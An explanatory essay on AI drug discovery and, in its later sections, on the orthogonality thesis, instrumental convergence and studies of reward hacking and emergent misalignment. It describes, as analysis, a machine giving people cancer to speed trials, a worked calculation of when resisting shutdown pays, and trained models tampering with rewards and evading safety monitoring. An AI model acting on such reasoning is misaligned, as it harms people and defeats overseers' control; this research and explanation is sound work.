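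The AlphaFold database now holds more than 200 million predicted protein structures, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule such as a drug. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Google's parent company Alphabet in 2021, has since built IsoDDE, a system that also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to a protein. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that this helps chemists choose which compounds are worth the expense of making and testing. Isomorphic says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in one benchmark, but nobody outside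 the company has replicated its results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

Predicted protein structures don't show which protein drives a disease. People have about 20,000 genes for making proteins, and AlphaFold can predict a shape for nearly all of those proteins, whether or not they are involved in cancer. A protein may have the same shape in a sick person as in a healthy one and do harm only because cells make too much of it, or make it in the wrong tissue. Structures also don't show how proteins work together, so researchers have to change a protein in a living system and see what happens.

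AlphaFold's developers could also check its predictions against known protein structures, so they could tell quickly whether it was improving. Drug researchers lack this advantage because they can't check a prediction that a drug will help patients until patients have taken it.

Within these limits, the time savings are substantial. According to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi*, Insilico finished the early discovery work on its fibrosis drug in 18 months after making and testing only 78 molecules, whereas getting a molecule ready for human testing usually takes four to five years. Novartis says it now takes an average of 18 months to two years to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, down from three years. Sanofi expects AI to cut the time it spends on early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half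 within five. These are the companies' own figures, but several competitors report similar gains.

Not every company has seen these savings. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, says his company had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none of the AI companies produced a working drug. The result is hard to interpret because the compounds may not have included a good drug.

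### Laboratory and animal tests

Chemists rarely get a molecule right the first time, so they make a version, test it on cells and use the results to design the next one. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of these cycles from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. Together, those changes would reduce 64 weeks of work to 12. Most of the reduction comes from better predictions, which let chemists skip versions that would have failed.

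Researchers then test the best molecule in animals to look for poisonous effects and work out a safe dose to try in people. AI is weaker at this stage. A drug that fits its target may also fit proteins elsewhere in the body, which can cause side effects. Alex Devereson of the consulting firm McKinsey told the same newspaper as Leiden that safety problems of this kind cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of development, and that current models predict them poorly. He thinks investors are funding the easiest problems instead of the most important ones.

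Animal tests can't establish how a drug will affect people either, because a mouse's biology differs from a person's. Marcus argues in *F Cancer* that AI keeps producing drugs that work in animals but are not safe enough for people, though he acknowledges that drugs designed by people have the same problem. A model that could predict human reactions better than mouse tests do would be extremely valuable, but building one would require far more data on how drugs behave in people, including drugs that failed.

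### Trials in people and approval

The table gives the purpose of each stage and the share of drugs that passed it. The rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group.

| Stage | Main question | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe in a small group, and at what dose? | 52% |
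| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large trial against a placebo or an existing drug? | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

A drug has to pass every stage, so its chance of approval when it enters phase 1 is the product of the four rates:

$$0.52 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 0.079$$

Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug's target matters in people. If better targets raised the phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 44% and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 8% to 12%. If regulators instead approved every drug they reviewed, the overall rate would rise only to 8.7%.

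Drug companies use AI during trials to find suitable patients and prepare paperwork for regulators. Sanofi says an AI-based approach saved at least a year by letting it skip a dose-finding study for its asthma drug lunsekimig. That is much more time than faster paperwork could save, but most of the trial process still consists of recruiting patients, treating them and waiting.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

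Rentosertib, Insilico's fibrosis drug, is probably the best test so far of using AI for both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial in China in which 71 patients took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The intervals are wide because each group had only 17 or 18 people, and they overlap. The drug may well work, but with groups this small,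 much of the difference could be due to chance.

The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will follow 320 patients at 47 centres for 52 weeks and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, and Xu expects approval three to four years after phase 3 began if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). So AI may have saved two or three years before the first human trial, but the last trial and the review will take at least as long.

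Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, has much stronger results. Two phase 3 trials enrolled a total of 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin. In a separate trial, Takeda compared zasocitinib with Sotyktu, an older pill that blocks the same enzyme. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Takeda announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed to a faster review and aims to decide whether to approve the drug in the first quarter of 2027.

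People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as one. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with software from Schrödinger that combines machine learning with physics simulations of how molecules interact. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says the public didn't hear about the achievement "because we weren't calling it AI". Simulating physics is an older technique that doesn't require a system to learn, so under a strict definition AI would get only part of the credit.

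Drugmakers already knew that blocking TYK2 could treat psoriasis. Zasocitinib shows that computers can help design a better drug for a known target, but it provides little evidence about whether they can find new targets. Rentosertib will help to answer that question.

A few drugs can't show whether AI improves the odds of success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted results across the industry. Between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, only ten drugs were counted, and four of them (40%) passed. At the historical pass rate of 29%, four or more drugs out of ten would pass about a third of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the phase 1 result, which suggests that AI helps companies make safer molecules, although the companies may also have picked targets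 whose risks they already understood.

A modest amount of new data should arrive soon. In March 2026, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in human trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were in early stages. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on the team, expects a sharp increase within three years. He doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and he doubts that regulators will approve them any sooner.

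None of Isomorphic's drugs is among them. In 2025 Hassabis said that the company would have drugs in trials by the end of that year, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. In late November, the company said only that it was in late preclinical development and "gearing up for clinical trials". Investors had just given it another $5 billion. Isomorphic reports good preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases, but it has not publicly named its drugs. The delay doesn't show that its methods have failed, but it means that the company, reportedly worth $50 billion, has no evidence yet from patients.

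As of late November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug from a company built around AI. Zasocitinib could become the first approved AI-designed drug in early 2027, though not everyone would call it AI-designed. AI has already contributed to one approved use of an older drug. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that purpose in 2022. Baricitinib had two advantages that few new treatments combine. Doctors already knew a lot about its safety from arthritis trials, and COVID-19 ran its course in weeks.

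### What faster discovery does to a 12-year project

Narasimhan gives 12 years as the average time to develop a drug, of which about four come before the first human trial. The bottleneck formula shows how much AI could save by speeding up only those four years. The part that AI can shorten is a third of the project, so $f = 1/3$. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - 1/3) + (1/3)/10} \approx 1.43$$

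and the project takes 8.4 years. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Before human trials | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (now) | 8 years (now) | 12 years | 1 |
| 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.2 |
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 |
| No time | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 10 |

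Narasimhan predicts that AI could bring the average down to eight years within the next decade. He expects it to save up to two years before human trials, so at least two more would have to come from the trials and the review. Even this forecast, which is more modest than Amodei's, depends on AI shortening those later stages by about a quarter.

A tenfold speed-up would allow only 1.2 years. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial gives each patient the drug for 52 weeks, which alone would use up most of that time.

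Narasimhan also hopes that AI will raise the approval rate for drugs entering trials from 8% to 12%, which would still leave 88% failing. If companies started the same number of trials, they would get 50% more new drugs. They would need about eight candidates for each approval instead of 12 or 13, which should also make each approved drug cheaper to develop.

### Why the forecasts differ

Hassabis is far more ambitious. He stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026 and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, but he still runs Isomorphic. In 2025 he said AI might be able to deal with all diseases within a decade. He has also suggested it could cut a decade of drug discovery to weeks, according to NDTV. In October 2026 he said curing cancer involves "hard things, but not impossible things", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis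 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Most drug executives who have commented publicly disagree. Leiden called another technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years "complete BS." Pascal Soriot, the head of AstraZeneca, said it was "maybe a little bit of a jump" to say AI would cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, the chief scientist of Regeneron, doesn't expect AI to cut development from 15 years to five. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly said it would be great if the AI companies cured one disease before talking about the rest.

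These executives aren't hostile to AI. AstraZeneca says it uses AI in every part of its research, and Eli Lilly and Novartis are both partners of Isomorphic. The executives also know from experience how often promising drugs fail, and technology companies mostly lack that experience. But they have a commercial interest too, because their companies' long experience and private data are worth more if AI can't do without them. GSK's chief scientist already regards Anthropic as a competitor. Hassabis has been raising money from investors who want to hear the opposite of what these executives say.

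Narasimhan is harder to place because he runs a drug company that works with Isomorphic and also sits on Anthropic's board. He thinks technology companies approach disease with an engineer's mindset and that the main disagreement is about how long it will take to fill the gaps in our knowledge of the body. He says AI learned language and programming well because people understand those subjects much better than biology. He expects AI's effect to fall between the two industries' predictions, so even he may regard his own figures as cautious.

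The forecasts depend heavily on what kind of AI each forecaster has in mind. Leiden's 50 companies and the time savings at Novartis are evidence about tools that already exist. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and a system that could reason about biology better than any scientist might solve problems that today's tools haven't. Past performance is a weak argument against that possibility but a stronger one against treating AlphaFold as proof of it, because AlphaFold solved a well-defined problem with plenty of data and a quick way to check the answer.

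David Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, has argued that general AI models aren't particularly good at biology or chemistry because developers trained them on human language. His objection is less convincing for Isomorphic, which builds models specifically to predict how molecules behave.

The physician Emilia Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, raises a different problem. In an essay that Marcus discusses, she argues that some useful drugs never reach patients because nobody can make enough money from them. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, which leaves the manufacturer with few sales. Tanespimycin, another of her examples, was difficult to produce and had little time left on its patent. Further investment made no financial sense, and a more intelligent chemist would not have changed that.

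Her argument applies to any AI, however capable, but it is weaker if AI makes drugs cheaper to develop. A drug that could earn $500 million is worth developing for $200 million but not for $1 billion. Antibiotics are a harder case because a company might not recover even a much smaller investment, and governments may have to pay for them in some other way. Marcus agrees with most of the essay but thinks Javorsky underestimates how much depends on better algorithms and how far researchers are from having them.

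### Whether AI could shorten the tests

Optimists can reply that all these calculations are based on trials largely as they are run now. AI might change the trials by giving researchers better targets, more reliable simulations or better ways to choose patients.

Good evidence suggests that better targets would help. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Genetic evidence is useful because a disease can't cause the variants a patient inherited, whereas it may cause a protein to be unusually common in patients. If AI found equally good evidence for many more targets, failures could become much less common. Successful trials would take just as long, but having fewer failures would free patients, doctors and money for other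 trials.

Simulation could save more time but is further off. Narasimhan accepts that development could speed up enormously if regulators became convinced that a computer could predict a drug's effects on the body with great confidence, because they might then require fewer trials. But he expects that companies will still have to test drugs in animals and then in people during the next decade. Regulators would presumably want the simulation to predict the results of many trials before those trials finished, which would take years even if the simulation was right from the start. It would also have to predict whether patients get better, since a model could have correctly predicted verubecestat's effect on amyloid and still been wrong about the drug's effect on memory.

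Choosing patients better may offer the quickest gains. Marcus points out that some failed drugs probably work in a subset of patients whom nobody knows how to identify. Suppose a drug helps only a quarter of people with a disease. In a trial of unselected patients, the average effect would be a quarter of what it is in the patients the drug helps, so the trial would need about 16 times as many people to detect it. If AI could identify the patients the drug helps, a trial might need 100 people instead of 1,600. Researchers would have to screen about 400 people to find those 100, but that is still far fewer than 1,600, and recruitment is one of the slowest parts of many trials.

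Smaller trials still have to last long enough for the disease to change. Psoriasis patients can see a difference within weeks, but a lung fibrosis trial needs about a year, and a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's may need many years. The optimists are right that testing could become considerably faster, and Narasimhan's eight years may prove too cautious if AI improves quickly. But the time saved will vary widely between diseases and will probably be smallest for some of the slow diseases that people most want AI to cure.

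### What a cure would have to mean

A cure also means different things for different diseases. Antibiotics can cure an infection by killing the bacteria that cause it. Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, can clear a patient's skin but doesn't remove the tendency to develop the disease. Rentosertib's trial will count as a success if patients lose lung capacity more slowly. In everyday speech, only the first is a cure, although the other two could matter a great deal to patients. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that even Amodei's original essay set different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness.

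The word is especially misleading for cancer, a large family of diseases in which cells multiply out of control. Different mutations drive different cancers, so a drug that works against one may do nothing to another. The cells within a single tumour also differ. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells and one in ten million resists a drug. The drug could kill all but the 100 resistant cells, which would then regrow the tumour. Adding a second drug might solve this if resistance to it were equally rare and independent of resistance to the first. Only one cell in 100 trillion would then resist both, so the tumour would probably contain none.

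Combinations of drugs already cure some cancers, including most childhood leukaemia, so the goal is not impossible. But each new combination needs its own evidence, and researchers may have to find different ones for many types of cancer. Saying that AI had cured cancer could reasonably mean that it had made deaths from every common type rare, whether through prevention, early detection or treatment, and a single discovery would be very unlikely to achieve that.

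The number of diseases is also a problem. Doctors recognise several thousand rare diseases, and most have no approved treatment. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, many for conditions that already have a treatment. If Narasimhan's higher success rate raised that number to 75, a decade would bring 750 new drugs, far too few to treat every disease unless many of them worked against several. Treatments that doctors could adapt to different diseases, such as gene editing, would help more than a faster supply of ordinary drugs.

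Confirming that a patient has been cured also takes time. Some breast cancers return more than ten years after treatment. Even if AI produced a drug in 2030 that completely eliminated such a cancer, doctors might not know until the 2040s whether the drug had cured patients or only delayed the cancer's return.

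## Why intelligence does not guarantee good aims

A system able to cure cancer would still have to pursue that goal, and in a way people could accept. I. J. Good attached a similar condition to his prediction of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The orthogonality thesis is the main argument against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would meet this condition by itself. People may be inclined to assume this because they associate wisdom with kindness.

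A "goal" here means an outcome that a system's choices reliably promote. A system can have goals in this sense without feeling anything.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, almost every point on it represents a possible agent, including an extremely intelligent one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

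Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. This skill helps an agent predict the results of its actions, but not decide which results to prefer. For example, a program that predicts how poisonous a molecule is can help a chemist avoid poisons or find them, and better predictions help equally with both. Similarly, an agent scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by earning whatever reward it is given, whether or not that reward is for something good.

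Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

He also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, unless it will occur on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered the preference irrational, and he may have been right. But the man could still be brilliant at planning, and might use that ability to schedule painful events for Tuesdays.

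### Possible, likely and actual

The orthogonality thesis is only that a capable system with bad aims is possible. Two further claims are that such a system is likely and that current training produces one. People often move from the first claim to the others without noticing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this move and suggests that it leads people to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

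Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't show how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal, but he also claims that it is probably easier to build one that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess if developers had to write the goal into the program, since a few lines of code can define pi and nobody can define human welfare. Developers of language models instead train them on human text and then reward certain kinds of output. It is far from clear that this would produce a system that values only the digits of pi more easily than one with roughly human values.

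Training doesn't choose an AI's goals at random, so the fact that most possible goals would be bad for people is weak evidence about which goals it will have. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish too, yet language models learn to write grammatical sentences. Whether training selects good aims as reliably as good grammar is an empirical question, and experiments with real models are much better evidence on it than the thesis that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims.

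### A machine told to cure cancer

A system can also cause harm by pursuing a goal that sounds good. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines asking a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. In the NZ Herald's account, the machine first reads all the literature and forms hypotheses, as an excellent researcher would. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* adds that the machine might then cause tumours in the entire population so that it could run more trials in parallel.

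A machine searching for a cancer cure could finish sooner by giving more people cancer, because the number of available patients limits how many clinical trials it can run. As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 promising drugs, and testing each one takes 500 patients and two years. With 50,000 patients available at a time, the machine can run 100 trials at once and needs 20 years to test every drug. If it gives cancer to another 450,000 people, it can run all the trials at once and finish in two years. A machine that chooses plans only by how soon they produce a cure will give those people cancer.

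A machine asked to cure cancer could, without any malice, give healthy people cancer in the process. It would achieve exactly what people asked for, but they wanted a cure so that fewer people would suffer from the disease. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to become conscious and invent its own goals. He compares the problem to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

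It is hard to fix the instruction by adding whatever it left out. Telling the machine to minimise deaths might not stop it from running deadly experiments, because cancer kills about ten million people a year and a cure 18 years sooner could save more people than the experiments would kill. Telling it never to harm anyone would rule out ordinary trials, since some volunteers always suffer side effects. Telling it to get everyone's consent would leave it free to mislead them. A developer could correct each of these mistakes after noticing it, but a more capable machine would find more unforeseen ways to satisfy the wording.

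A superintelligence would probably understand what people meant, but understanding an intention affects what a system does only if its goal depends on that intention. A tax adviser can understand what a law was for and still use the loophole, because the client is paying for a lower bill.

Today's language models take requests in ordinary language, and developers reward them for responding sensibly, so Russell's example poorly predicts how a current chatbot would respond to the same request. It is a better warning about training a powerful system to maximise a fixed score, such as how quickly it finds working drugs.

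Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he explains that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". Such a machine would treat the request to cure cancer as one piece of evidence and people's horror at its plan as another. It would also need a good understanding of human error, because smoking is not evidence that people want lung cancer. This may be a promising design, but developers would have to choose it and make it work. Greater intelligence alone would not turn a machine with a fixed objective into one that defers to people.

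### Convergent instrumental goals

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, some of its behaviour might be predictable, because the same few steps help achieve many different goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced systems would therefore tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from change, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis.

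Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot would also resist being made to play checkers, because that would take time away from chess. More computers would improve its play, so it would have a reason to break into other people's machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, once suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into supercomputers.

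A simple inequality shows when resisting shutdown would serve a system's goal:

$$pV > c$$

- $p$ is how much resisting lowers the chance of shutdown.
- $V$ is how much the system expects to achieve if it keeps running, as measured by its own goal.
- $c$ is what resisting would cost, by the same measure.

Suppose a system's goal is to test as many compounds as possible, and it would test another 10,000 if it kept running. If resisting would remove a 5% chance of shutdown, the system would gain 500 compounds on average. That outweighs the effort of resisting if the same effort would have tested only 100 compounds. But if resisting also creates a 10% chance that people will notice and shut the system down, it would lose about 1,000 compounds on average, so it does better by not resisting. Not resisting is also better if its job is nearly finished, because few compounds are left to test.

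This example suggests that the problem could get worse as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can usually achieve more by continuing and may be better at avoiding detection. Good behaviour can also be a means to another goal. Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn on them once it didn't. Years of useful medical research would therefore not prove that a system cared about patients.

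Even a modest goal may not remove the incentive to gather resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can then use more resources to check that there are 32, and to check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do.

These tendencies have exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not try to preserve any one copy, and resources may take more effort to obtain than they are worth.

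Yann LeCun objects that machines need not have such drives. People want to survive and dominate because evolution shaped them that way, and nobody has to build those desires into a machine. This is a good reply to people who expect AI to have human instincts, but Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on instincts. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. He notes that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but most people file one because not filing would interfere with their other plans.

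LeCun's objection is more effective against the claim that resistance to shutdown is inevitable. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so both men can accept that a designer might remove them. How difficult that would be remains in dispute.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes the more technical argument that an algorithm searches only the options its designers define, and that its goal has no meaning outside them. This is correct for ordinary game programs. AlphaGo Zero searches only moves on a Go board, so more computing power would improve its play but never extend its search to its own power supply. But a language model that can write programs, send messages and use the internet has far more options. Some of them affect whether people can shut it down, so the objection doesn't rule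 out instrumental goals in such a system.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The best-known recent criticism of the orthogonality thesis also centers on the breadth of a system's options. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

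Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which includes every important human ability, among them the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a goal someone else has supplied. They compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, whereas the general has to keep asking which goals matter and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

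Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program. People who believe superintelligence is dangerous assume that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon argue that if the program can look beyond the board to find threats, it should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

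Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could question its goal but would need some standard to judge it by. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Until it changes its goal, it judges every choice by the number of paperclips that will result. Changing the goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps it. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine unless it agrees to protect ecosystems, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal, but only because doing so produces more paperclips.

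Häggström also disputes that the Go program must be missing something if it never concludes that killing people is bad. More intelligence makes a system less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim "killing people is bad" is also false whenever killing people doesn't affect the number of wins. The program would understand what people mean by "bad" but have no reason to act on that meaning.

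His reply works well for an agent with one precise and permanent goal, but, as Müller and Cannon point out, people often reconsider a goal because it conflicts with another. A trained language model may also have many inconsistent tendencies instead of a single goal, in which case reflection could change its behaviour a great deal. But the change might not be for the better, since a model could resolve a conflict between honesty and high scores by giving up honesty.

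Müller and Cannon have found a weakness in the claim that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it started with, but they have not shown that its goals would be good. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Häggström's argument about standards fails if there is an objective standard that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths are called moral realists. But Häggström points out that realism alone is not enough to make a superintelligence good. Three claims would all have to be true:

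- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that discovers them will act on them.

Philosophers disagree about all three claims. If each had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, so this calculation only illustrates how much has to be true for the objection to hold.

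It is especially doubtful that knowing what is right would make an intelligent system do it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. On this view, a machine could believe that an experiment was wrong and run it anyway. Kant, by contrast, thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, could survive even if Hume was mistaken. Even if fully understanding a moral truth would move anyone to act on it, a system might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed for that understanding.

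This reply protects the thesis partly by defining intelligence narrowly. A narrow definition is reasonable when asking what a powerful machine might do, because a machine that plans well can be dangerous whether or not a philosopher would call it fully rational. Häggström also admits a weakness in his own argument that a paperclip machine would keep its goal. The argument assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, which is part of what a moral realist would deny.

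Even if all three claims were true, people might not like the result. Bostrom has considered the possibility that hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is objectively true. Human bodies are not the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace everyone, including the patients it was supposed to cure, with something more efficient.

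### Values learned from human writing

The objection that best fits current AI is that a language model may absorb human values along with human knowledge, because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of praise, blame, advice and arguments about right and wrong. This could happen whether or not there are moral truths to discover. Bostrom similarly wrote that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives and might keep some of them after it became superintelligent, though he warned that they could also be corrupted along the way.

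A language model is a much less direct copy. To predict text well, it has to learn how a devoted doctor writes, but also how a fraudster or a torturer does. It learns about many people's values without necessarily adopting any of them. Later training makes some behaviour more likely, and it can favour bad behaviour by accident, as when DeepSeek's model exploited flaws in its preference rewards. Human values are not always reassuring either, since people have often treated others terribly when they had the power to.

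Still, the objection is a good reason to doubt that current methods are likely to produce a capable system with bad aims. A model that has learned what people care about is a far better starting point than one that knows nothing and has a score to maximise. Developers don't have to define kindness if they can get the model to act on the understanding it already has.

But in that case, the good aims would come from the writing and from the developers' later choices, not from the model's capability. If a system learned medicine without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, it would have no human values to absorb. Developers therefore have to make a model benevolent as well as capable. They can't assume that a model able to design a cure would test it in a way that patients would accept.

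## What trained models show about capability and aims

The examples, human ratings and computed rewards used in training all make a model more likely to do whatever scores well, which can differ from what its developers wanted. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model can learn to flatter them. If a program rewards any code that passes its tests, a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

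### When cheating scores better

Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model honestly solves a type of programming problem 30% of the time. It also has a shortcut that fools the tests 90% of the time, but the developer's checks catch half of those attempts and give them no reward. If each accepted solution gets a reward of 1, honest attempts average 0.3 and the shortcut averages 0.45, so training favours the shortcut. The developer would have to catch the shortcut more than two thirds of the time for honest attempts to get the higher average reward. If a problem is impossible, honest attempts get no reward, so training favours any shortcut that sometimes succeeds.

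A model that is better at programming solves more problems honestly, so it gains less from cheating. But it also finds more shortcuts, and training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has tried it.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports on a model the size of Anthropic's Opus, which researchers trained on 80 real training environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well when there was no obvious grader. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the result shows that reward hacking can lead to such behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

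### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

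The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

OpenAI researchers found the same effect with other kinds of bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

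Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. This result is more surprising because a reward is only a number, with no malicious text for the model to copy. It suggests that the model could already produce the bad behaviour and that training made that behaviour more likely.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on bad advice may push a model to act like one of the villains it learned to imitate in pretraining, whatever the task.

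The researchers also removed the misalignment by training the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples. A few thousand examples had made a capable model malicious, and presumably neither round of training changed most of what it knew. This directly supports the part of the orthogonality thesis that matters in practice, that knowing a lot does not determine a model's aims. It is also encouraging that the repair took so few examples.

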